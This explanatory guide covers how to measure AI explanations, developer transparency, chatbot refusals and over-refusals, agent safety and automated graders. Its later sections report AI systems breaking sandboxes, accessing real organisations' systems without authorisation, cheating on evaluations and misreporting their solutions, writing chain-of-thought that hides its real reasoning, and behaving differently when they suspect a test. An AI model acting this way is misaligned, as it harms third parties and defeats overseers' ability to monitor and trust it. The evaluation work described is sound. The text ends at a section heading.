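Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested explanations from language models with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

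Overall accuracy can hide this effect. Suppose the loan program is right about 80 of 100 applications. Without explanations, officers accept 56 of its 80 right answers and correct 10 of its 20 errors, so their accuracy is 66%. With explanations, they accept 68 right answers but correct only 5 errors, and their accuracy rises to 73%. The bank would conclude that explanations help, although its officers now miss 15 of the program's errors instead of 10. They would have scored 80% by never overruling the program. Testers should report results separately for cases the program gets right and cases it gets wrong.

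### Why satisfaction is a poor substitute

Asking people whether they like an explanation is much easier than testing what they do with it, and NIST's catalogue includes a questionnaire for this, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. But what people say about an explanation can differ from how they perform with it. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula rated their confidence in the model's predictions 0.25 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people with the eight-feature black box, but they didn't follow the predictions any more closely. The difference in confidence was small, and the second experiment didn't reproduce it.

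A more basic problem is that people can't report a mistake they haven't noticed. Someone who overlooked the three bathrooms had no reason to be dissatisfied. Ratings are better for finding out whether applicants would bother to read an explanation.

### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like an explanation, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this can happen and a test for each.

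| What goes wrong | Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then writes a justification for it | Add a hint that changes the answer | The reasoning doesn't mention the hint |
| Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Delete or alter steps | Performance doesn't fall as it should |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the text but keep its meaning | Performance falls |

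Hint tests have produced the most widely quoted figures. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download) 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints such as a professor's supposed opinion. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. The faithfulness rate, the share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young cites earlier results of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

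These numbers depend heavily on who or what judges whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A keyword search gave an overall acknowledgement rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models raised it to 82.6%, while a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7%.

The gap was widest for hints that invite the model to agree with somebody, at 97.3% for the panel method and 53.9% for Claude. Claude had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer, while the keyword search accepted any mention. Suppose a model writes "the professor suggests B, but I'll work it out myself", and then argues for B. The reasoning mentions the hint but doesn't present it as a reason for the answer. The choice of method also changed the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B placed first under the panel method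 and seventh under Claude. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without the judge's instructions.

Even a perfect judge could check only for influences that testers planted, and a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Testing the reasoning steps themselves covers more. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether steps are necessary for the answer and whether they are sufficient to produce it, across 16 leading models. This method has similar weaknesses to other removal tests, because a model may fill in a missing step or react oddly to a gap it would never have left.

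A newer approach compares a model's written reasoning with its internal computation. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate the computation into words at each point in the reasoning and train a classifier to detect when the reasoning does not faithfully reflect that computation. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

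The latest company results, which Davies and Bearman reviewed up to mid-October 2026, are mixed. OpenAI's September report on GPT-6 Astra suggested that its reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. The model was also much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which would make it easier to hide things but doesn't prove that it does. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though its more powerful models do better. Google DeepMind doesn't systematically report faithfulness. None of the three companies publishes a full set of tests for all three problems, and they measure faithfulness differently, so a buyer can't use their figures to rank the models.

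### Counting what developers disclose

Transparency is broader than explanation, which concerns particular outputs. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) also includes openness about decisions made before training and effects on society after release. Reviewers usually measure transparency by counting how many items on a checklist a developer has disclosed.

The best-known checklist is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers companies that build large general-purpose models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclose the size of their training data or have a policy for reporting security incidents. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December.

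Part of the fall may be due to stricter marking. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. The companies scored also changed, and only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. But some of the decline reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

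A total score can also hide what a developer has stopped disclosing. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of the indicators to 41 language-model releases and found an average score of 8.9. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 added three disclosures and dropped three others. None of the 41 releases met the requirement on overlap between training data and test questions, so readers can't easily tell whether a benchmark score reflects leaked answers.

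Different checklists can give very different impressions of the same company. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU AI Act requires. Open models from OpenAI and Meta scored 31 out of 42, or 74%. On the Stanford index, both companies were in a middle group that averaged 36%. Neither percentage is a general measure of openness, because the two checklists contain different questions and the Stanford index assesses companies through their flagship models.

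A low score does not prove bad conduct either. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores what AI providers disclose about their models, cautions that its scorecard measures only what outsiders can see. A company may test its models thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a great deal about poor tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies often disclosed evaluation results without enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them.

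Complete and accurate disclosure doesn't mean that anyone understands the system. The loan program's provider could publish its training data, code and parameters, and a rejected applicant would still not know what to change. More information can even get in the way, as it did in the apartment experiments. To test the documentation, the bank could ask its loan officers to use it to find out whether the provider tested the program on self-employed applicants, then record how many get the right answer and how long they take.

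## Measuring the safety of language models and agents

A thoroughly documented chatbot can still give dangerous advice. Testers measure a system's safety by sending it selected requests and judging what it writes and, if it can also act, what it does.

### Refusals, false refusals and toxicity

| Metric | How testers calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-output rate | Responses with harmful content / all responses | How bad the harm is |
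| Compliance rate | Requests the model carries out / all requests | Whether the requests were harmful |
| Full false refusal rate | Harmless requests the model declines outright / all harmless requests | Harmful requests it answers |
| Partial false refusal rate | Harmless requests the model answers only in part, out of caution / all harmless requests | Harmful requests it answers |
| Toxicity score | A classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely readers are to find a text rude or abusive | Harm in polite language |

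A compliance rate of 90% is good when the requests are for help with a budget but alarming when they are for help with fraud. Even for harmful requests, the compliance rate can differ from the harmful-output rate, because a model may agree to help with fraud but give useless instructions. When testers attack the model to get harmful outputs, they usually report an attack success rate, which also depends on the number of attempts.

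Partial refusals are easy to miss. Suppose a customer asks the bank's debt-advice chatbot, "How do I kill an automatic payment?" If the chatbot reacts to the word "kill" and says it can't help, that is a full false refusal. If it explains what automatic payments are but won't say how to stop one, that is a partial false refusal, which a keyword check would probably count as a helpful answer.

Toxicity scores measure how abusive text sounds, so they can miss harmful advice and penalise helpful responses. "You can safely ignore the court summons" is polite and would score close to zero, but a customer who followed that advice could lose their home. A chatbot that quotes a debt collector's abusive message to explain the customer's rights might get a high score. Averages also hide rare, highly toxic responses. If 99 responses score 0.02 and one scores 0.95, the average is only about 0.03, so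 testers should also report the share of responses above a cut-off.

### Why refusal and false refusal belong together

A model that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request, so testers also need requests that look suspicious but are harmless. Suppose the bank tries two models on 200 requests of each kind.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmful request | 196 of 200 (98%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
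| Fully refuses a harmless request | 60 of 200 (30%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Partially refuses a harmless request | 30 of 200 (15%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |

A buyer who saw only the first row would choose model A without knowing how many more honest customers it turns away. Suppose that in a typical month the bank receives 50 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones like those in the test. Model A would answer one of the harmful requests, and model B would answer five. Model A would also turn away 300 honest customers, compared with 20 for model B, and give another 150 only part of an answer, compared with 30. Relative to model B, model A turns away 70 more honest customers for each harmful answer it prevents. That may be worthwhile if the harmful requests are about building weapons, but probably not if they are about hiding a second credit card from a spouse.

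A company can also report a change in refusals without showing whether correct or false refusals changed. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than the previous version. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop can't confirm this, because a filter blocks fewer requests both when it makes fewer false refusals and when it lets more harmful requests through.

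When Fable blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead. A biologist with a harmless question may therefore get a worse answer. This is similar to a partial false refusal, but a tester who counted only refusals would miss it.

### Weighting failures by severity

A harmful-output rate counts every failure equally. Suppose the bank tests two chatbots in 1,000 conversations each. Chatbot C makes ten sarcastic remarks about customers' spending. Chatbot D's only failure is telling a customer to ignore a court summons. C's rate is 1% and D's is 0.1%, so D looks ten times as safe.

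Testers can correct for this by giving each level of severity s a weight wₛ. If nₛ of N responses fail at that level, then:

severity-weighted rate = Σ (wₛ × nₛ) / N

If a sarcastic remark has a weight of 1 and advice that could make someone lose their home has a weight of 100, C scores 0.01 and D scores 0.1, so C now looks safer. The order reverses at a weight of 10. Testers should publish the number of failures at each level so that readers who disagree with the weights can try their own.

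Some failures should have a separate limit, because avoiding 100 sarcastic remarks does not make up for causing someone to lose their home. Grave failures are also rare, so they are hard to measure. Chatbot C had none in 1,000 conversations, but by the rule of three its true rate of grave failures could be as high as 0.3%, three times what the bank measured for D. Before choosing C, the bank should run many more conversations about court papers, evictions and other subjects where a mistake could be disastrous. It should also say which benchmark or set of requests produced each rate, since safety benchmarks often rank the same models differently.

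### Outcome and process metrics for agents

An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, over many steps. Its final answer can be correct even if it did something unacceptable along the way. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents, therefore recommends two sets of metrics. Outcome metrics cover what the agent achieved, such as the share of tasks it completed, and the risk of a catastrophe. Process metrics cover how it carried out the task, such as how often it violated a constraint and how much of its activity the logs recorded.

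Suppose the bank asks an agent to arrange a repayment plan that Maria can afford. The agent produces a good plan on time, so it passes the outcome test. But it fails the process test because, to estimate Maria's income, it opened her former husband's account without permission. The bank would miss this if it checked only the finished plan.

Measuring task completion and compliance with permissions together can change which agent looks better. In 100 test cases, agent E arranges a good plan in 90 but breaks a permission in 15 of those. Agent F arranges a good plan in 84 and breaks a permission in two of those. Although E completes more tasks overall, F completes more within its permissions, 82 compared with 75.

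An agent's violation rate also depends on whether the tester measures it per step or per task. An agent with a 0.2% chance of exceeding its permissions at each step, independently of the other steps, has a nearly 10% chance of doing so at least once in a 50-step task.

Qi and colleagues' approach suggests four things to settle before testing an agent:

1. Write down the goal, the constraints and the budget. Nobody can count violations of a rule that the bank never stated. The constraints should distinguish absolute limits from preferences.
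2. Check the logs. A count of zero violations means little if the logs omit half of the agent's actions, or if the agent can edit them.
3. Test the whole system, including its tools and permissions. Qi and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, through which a specially written email could expose private data without the user clicking on anything. A test of how the model answers questions in a chat could easily miss this.
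4. Choose the metrics and release limits for the particular use. The bank might refuse to launch a payment agent after a single unauthorised payment, but accept some errors from an agent that drafts letters for staff to check.

An outcome metric can miss what a model does while completing a task. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, set Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. This is a process violation rate of 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 36%. A score for retrieving the data would not include those actions. UK AISI had switched on internet access and the model ran without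 its usual cyber safeguards, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary customers.

Outcome metrics can measure outcomes incorrectly. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flaws in the tasks of seven and in the scoring of seven. In one benchmark, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. A do-nothing agent can pass a task when the right response is to change nothing, for example because the rules don't allow a refund. Running such an agent takes little effort and gives a useful baseline for other agents' scores.

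Many agent benchmarks also use a language model to play the customer. Caban cites research in which an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. A bank that changes this model between two tests could mistake a higher success rate for an improvement in its agent.

### Models that recognise tests

A safety score is useful only if the system behaves in real use much as it did in the test, but models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. When UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

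That figure does not show that the model decided it was in a test, or that its suspicion made it behave better. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing how often the model considers the possibility of a test during real use. If it does so in 96% of real tasks too, the suspicion gives it little reason to behave differently in tests, but if it does so in only 5% of them, good test results are much weaker evidence.

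Counting how often models say they are being tested can also understate how often they recognise a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions.

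Pogorelec reports that Anthropic tested its model Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% means little, but the drop from 39% is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Mythos 5 in this sandbox.

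The sandbox results can't show how much of that fall would carry over to real use. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The 3.1% and UK AISI's 96% come from different tests, so combining them doesn't show that the good behaviour was an act.

Experiments that change what a model knows about the test are more informative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The blogger calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single task.

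Models don't always score better when they recognize a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect. A correct description moved the success rate in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. The Fable result fits this pattern, because the added line also told the model what the benchmark measured.

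The most serious possibility is that a system hides bad behaviour until after the test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, warns that a system that can both deceive and recognise tests could look harmless throughout an evaluation. Hobbhahn (2025), one of its researchers, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers reduced models' awareness of tests and decreased when they increased it.

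*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to reject the same argument if a developer uses it to dismiss a bad result on the grounds that the model thought nobody real was at risk. In replications of UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming that its targets were simulated, but its reasons for believing this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

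The bank can test for this problem by running the same tasks with and without a line stating what the test measures. If the violation rate changes a lot, neither rate is a reliable guide to real use. The bank can then compare test runs with logs of similar real work, as OpenAI has begun to do. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators also need access to a model's internals, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

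### Systems that aim at the scoring

A system can also focus on its score instead of its task. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. It reported in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning about the scoring.

An agent can chase a number during a test, as Goodhart's law usually describes people doing, and keeping the questions secret beforehand doesn't prevent this. Suppose the bank scores an agent by the share of complaints it closes. The agent closes 95 of 100, but only 70 of those 95 customers say it solved their problem. It may have closed the other 25 because closing them counted as success. The bank could get a better measure by asking customers a week later, provided the agent can't choose whom to ask or edit the answers.

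UK AISI uses an automated monitor to count attempts to cheat in its evaluations. It adjusted the monitor to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples that people had found. The monitor may still miss some attempts, so the institute treats the counts as lower bounds.

One of those evaluations was impossible to solve because of a configuration error, and the model's persistent attempts to cheat set off a security alert. Testers can include impossible tasks deliberately, in a properly isolated environment. If an agent passes one, either it cheated or the scoring is broken. The pass rate on impossible tasks doesn't show how often agents cheat on ordinary ones, though, because an agent with an honest way to succeed has less reason to cheat.

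### What reading transcripts adds

A transcript is a record of what an agent wrote and did during a run. Reading it can show whether the agent failed because it respected a restriction or because it never reached the difficult part, and whether it succeeded honestly. When a grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice skimmed the transcripts, found the model's account convincing and suspected that the grader was faulty. A closer reading showed that the grader was right, because the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions did not match those in its code. Readers therefore have to check an agent's claims against its actions.

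Transcripts can also reveal harm that no metric measured. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in by its agents, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

But this review also missed an incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its automated search of about 141,000 transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

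People could not have done this alone, since reading just the 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 77 working years. But finding four known incidents is a weak test of the search, because a search that detected only half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four. All four also came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, so the search might be worse at finding incidents that look different.

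Transcripts may also become less informative as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many properties that let a monitor catch an agent's bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the UK AISI researchers expected.

A bank with a few thousand transcripts can do better than rely on a search. Its staff can read every run that triggered a serious alert, every run with a surprisingly good score, and a random sample of the rest. The sample can reveal problems that nobody knew to search for. If careful readers find no violations in it, the rule of three gives an upper bound on how common recognisable violations are among the runs it was drawn from.

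## Using automated graders and correcting their errors

A busy chatbot has far more conversations than people can read, so testers leave most of the scoring to automated graders. Automated grading costs little. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) report paying between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 verdicts from five 2026 language models. But a grader's mistakes don't cancel out as the number of outputs grows. If its false alarms outnumber the real failures it misses, the reported failure rate will be too high whether it scores a hundred outputs or a million.

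### Three kinds of grader

| Grader | How it works | What it suits | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, such as exact match | Compares the output with a stored answer, or runs a test on it | Dates, sums, multiple-choice answers, code | Rejects a right answer in an unexpected form |
| Trained classifier | Learns from examples that people have labelled | One narrow question asked very often, such as whether a text is abusive | Misjudges kinds of text that its examples didn't include |
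| Language model with a rubric | Reads the output alongside written criteria | Open-ended answers, such as advice | Reacts to style or order instead of content |

A fixed rule gives the same verdict every time, so checking its consistency will not reveal that it is a bad rule. Caban describes a rule that accepts any answer containing "Paris" when the question asks for the capital of France. It would accept an answer saying the capital is Madrid, not Paris. The bank could use a fixed rule to check the date in a letter, but it needs a language model or a person to check whether the letter explains the decision.

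### Known biases of language-model graders

Many graders compare two answers and pick the better one, and their verdicts used to depend heavily on the order of the answers. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the answers and counted how many verdicts changed, beyond those that change when the same request is repeated. The swap changed 37 in 100 verdicts for one model from 2024 and 21 for another, but at most 6 for each of the five models from 2026. Typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, typically cost 37 times less than the 2026 language models, but swapping the answers still changed up to 24 in 100 of their verdicts.

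A grader can be consistent and still have this bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders, and one of the most consistent, Qwen 3 8B, was also the most biased. Its verdicts hardly changed across repeated tests (a reliability of 0.992), but its share of verdicts for the first answer was 19 percentage points away from 50%, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Testers can remove most of the effect by asking in both orders and averaging the results.

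Graders no longer generally favour long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 graders. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, all five models from 2026 penalised padding, sometimes so heavily that they rejected the better answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of five somewhat older models favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. A correlation near zero can also hide opposite reactions to padding and useful detail, so each is worth testing separately.

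Tone still strongly affects automated graders. When Lukassen and colleagues replaced the better answer with a version rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Tone also biased the 2026 language models. Some of this effect may be sound judgement, because the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear.

Graders also tend to favour their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this using objective criteria that a program can check. Graders could be over 50% more likely to wrongly pass an answer that failed a criterion if they had written it themselves. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted scores by up to ten points. Combining several graders reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Hiding who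 wrote each answer doesn't help much either. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that the bias persisted when this information was hidden and was about 8% smaller when graders had it.

The wording of the instructions can matter more than any of this. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of a grader's instructions and found that wording alone changed the measured rate of harmful outputs by up to 24.2 percentage points. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching between two prompts with the same meaning reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these differences could be the grader's ordinary inconsistency, but *JudgeSense* (2026) allowed for that with 25 graders and still found that rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks it tested.

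Clear instructions may also fail to change how a grader judges. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 graders definitions of safety that differed from the ones they had apparently learned in training, and the graders mostly kept applying the learned ones. If the bank considers recommending a second loan harmful, it can't assume that a grader will apply that standard just because it is in the rubric.

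### Agreement beyond chance

Testers usually validate an automated grader by comparing its verdicts with a person's, but the percentage on which they agree can be very misleading when failures are rare. If the grader and the person each flag eight of 100 outputs, they agree on 84% of the outputs even when they flag none of the same ones.

| | Second rater flags it | Second rater doesn't |
|---|---|---|
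| First rater flags it | 3 | 5 |
| First rater doesn't | 5 | 87 |

They agree on 90%, but of the 13 outputs that at least one of them flagged, they agree on only three. If each had flagged 8% of the outputs at random, they would still have agreed on about 85% (0.08 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.92). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then:

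κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here κ is (0.90 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or 0.32. The raters achieved about a third of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

NIST specifies kappa for exactly two annotators. For larger or changing groups, Caban recommends related coefficients such as Krippendorff's alpha, and proposes a minimum of 0.80 when a score is used to decide whether to deploy a system. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no coefficient that corrects for chance.

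When failures are very rare, a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply even though the raters agree on nearly everything. Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1, which calculates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of outputs flagged. In the example, chance agreement is 0.147 and AC1 is 0.88. But two raters who each flagged 8% of outputs at random would have an AC1 of about 0.83 and a kappa of zero. Kappa is therefore the better check on a grader that has to find rare failures. Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate either statistic.

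A grader that agrees well with the labels on one task may not do so on another. Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 graders by kappa on several benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on a benchmark that compares graders with human preferences, but 20th on one with objectively correct answers. On the second benchmark, it matched 66% of the labels but had a kappa of only 0.28.

### How to validate a grader

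1. Draw a random sample of outputs from each system under test. Have qualified people label them without seeing the grader's verdicts.
2. For each system separately, calculate the grader's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of acceptable outputs it flags). Give a confidence interval for both.
3. Calculate kappa between the grader and the human labels.
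4. Test for known biases. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, suggest two checks that need no new human labels: make some outputs worse on purpose, which should lower their scores, and reword others without changing their quality, which should not.
5. Fix the model version, the instructions and the settings, and publish them. With different instructions, the same model is in effect a different grader.
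6. Repeat the validation after any change. Companies sometimes update hosted models without notice, so the bank should also rerun the grader on its labelled sample every month or so.

If only the grader has changed, the bank can reuse its human labels. If the chatbot has changed, people have to label some of its new outputs, because the grader may make different mistakes on them.

### Correcting the observed rate

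A tester can use the two error rates from step 2 to estimate the true failure rate. Suppose the bank's grader checks 10,000 chatbot conversations for advice that leaves out a step the customer needs, and flags 12% of them. Its sensitivity is 85% and its false-positive rate is 5%.

Let θ be the true rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The grader flags a share s of the real failures and a share f of everything else, so the observed rate p is:

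p = s × θ + f × (1 − θ) = f + (s − f) × θ

Subtracting f and dividing by (s − f) gives the correction:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

For the bank, that is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05), or 8.75%. The estimated counts show where the flags come from.

| | Advice incomplete | Advice complete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 744 | 456 | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 131 | 8,669 | 8,800 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

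Only about 744 of the 1,200 flags (62%) are right. A manager who saw the raw figure would overestimate the problem by about 60%.

The corrected rate is less certain than it looks, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for its variance. If people have labelled m₁ failures and m₀ acceptable outputs, and the grader has scored n outputs, then:

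variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Suppose the bank's error rates come from a random sample of 400 conversations, with 35 failures and 365 acceptable ones. The 95% interval for the true rate then runs from about 5.8% to 11.7%. An interval that ignored the grader's errors would run from 11.4% to 12.6% and exclude the corrected rate. About three-quarters of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, so labelling more acceptable conversations would narrow the interval most.

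*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a language model's judgements of whether 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. People had labelled 164 pairs, and the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 94. With so few errors to count, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their intervals, and anyone else using the formula should too.

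### Why the grader can't measure a rate of one in a thousand

Suppose the bank uses an equally accurate grader to look for harmful advice, which occurs in one conversation in 1,000. In 10,000 conversations, the grader would flag about 508, of which eight or nine would be real. If there were no harmful advice, it would flag about 500. Chance can move that number by about 43 in either direction, so the bank couldn't tell the two situations apart. If the grader flagged 480, the formula would give a negative rate.

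Grading more conversations would not solve this. If the real false-positive rate were 5.1% instead of 5.0%, the extra false alarms would outnumber the harmful conversations the grader finds. To estimate the harm rate to within half its value, the bank would need people to label over a million acceptable conversations to measure the false-positive rate precisely enough. Labelling about 15,000 random conversations by hand would give the same precision. The grader is still useful for picking out conversations for people to read.

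### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many machine labels with a few human ones in a different way. It starts from the human labels and uses the grader to correct for an unlucky sample:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all outputs − grader's rate in the sample)

Suppose people find incomplete advice in 8% of the 400 sampled conversations. The grader flags 11% of the same 400, but 12% of all 10,000, so the sample seems to contain slightly fewer failures than the full set. In the original method, λ is 1, and the estimate is 9%. A later version, PPI++, sets λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a grader like the bank's, λ is about 0.6, so the estimate is 8.6%.

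If the grader is poor, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone. The correction formula, by contrast, divides by (s − f), which is close to zero for a poor grader, so small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result.

Even with the bank's fairly good grader, the precision of the estimate depends on the method. With 400 human labels, the 95% interval extends about 2.8 points either side of the estimate if the bank ignores the grader, 3.0 points if it uses the correction formula and 2.0 points if it uses PPI++. The formula is slightly less precise than using no grader, while PPI++ is about as precise as using 750 human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than the formula.

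The formula does have one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which needs a labelled sample that is representative of the outputs being measured. The formula still works if the labelled set has a different share of failures, as long as the grader's error rates are the same. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, in which the other methods they tried became biased. A bank that labelled conversations in January could therefore use the formula in June even if the chatbot had become worse, provided the grader's error rates had not changed.

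### Comparing two systems

That condition often fails when a tester compares systems. A grader can be equally accurate on two systems but err in different directions, as with the attack success rates of two equally safe models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can badly distort a comparison. Two older models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large graded their responses. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

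| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with shared error rates made the mistake larger. PPI++ put the right model ahead but exaggerated its lead. The grader was too weak. It marked Gemma's right answers as correct only 9 percentage points more often than Gemma's wrong answers, compared with 38 points for Qwen. Fiedler recommends publishing this gap for each system and making a weaker claim if the gap is small or differs between systems.

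On maths questions, the gaps looked acceptable and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the formula with shared error rates gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. A bank choosing between two similar chatbots should therefore label outputs from both.

### A September 2026 comparison of six graders

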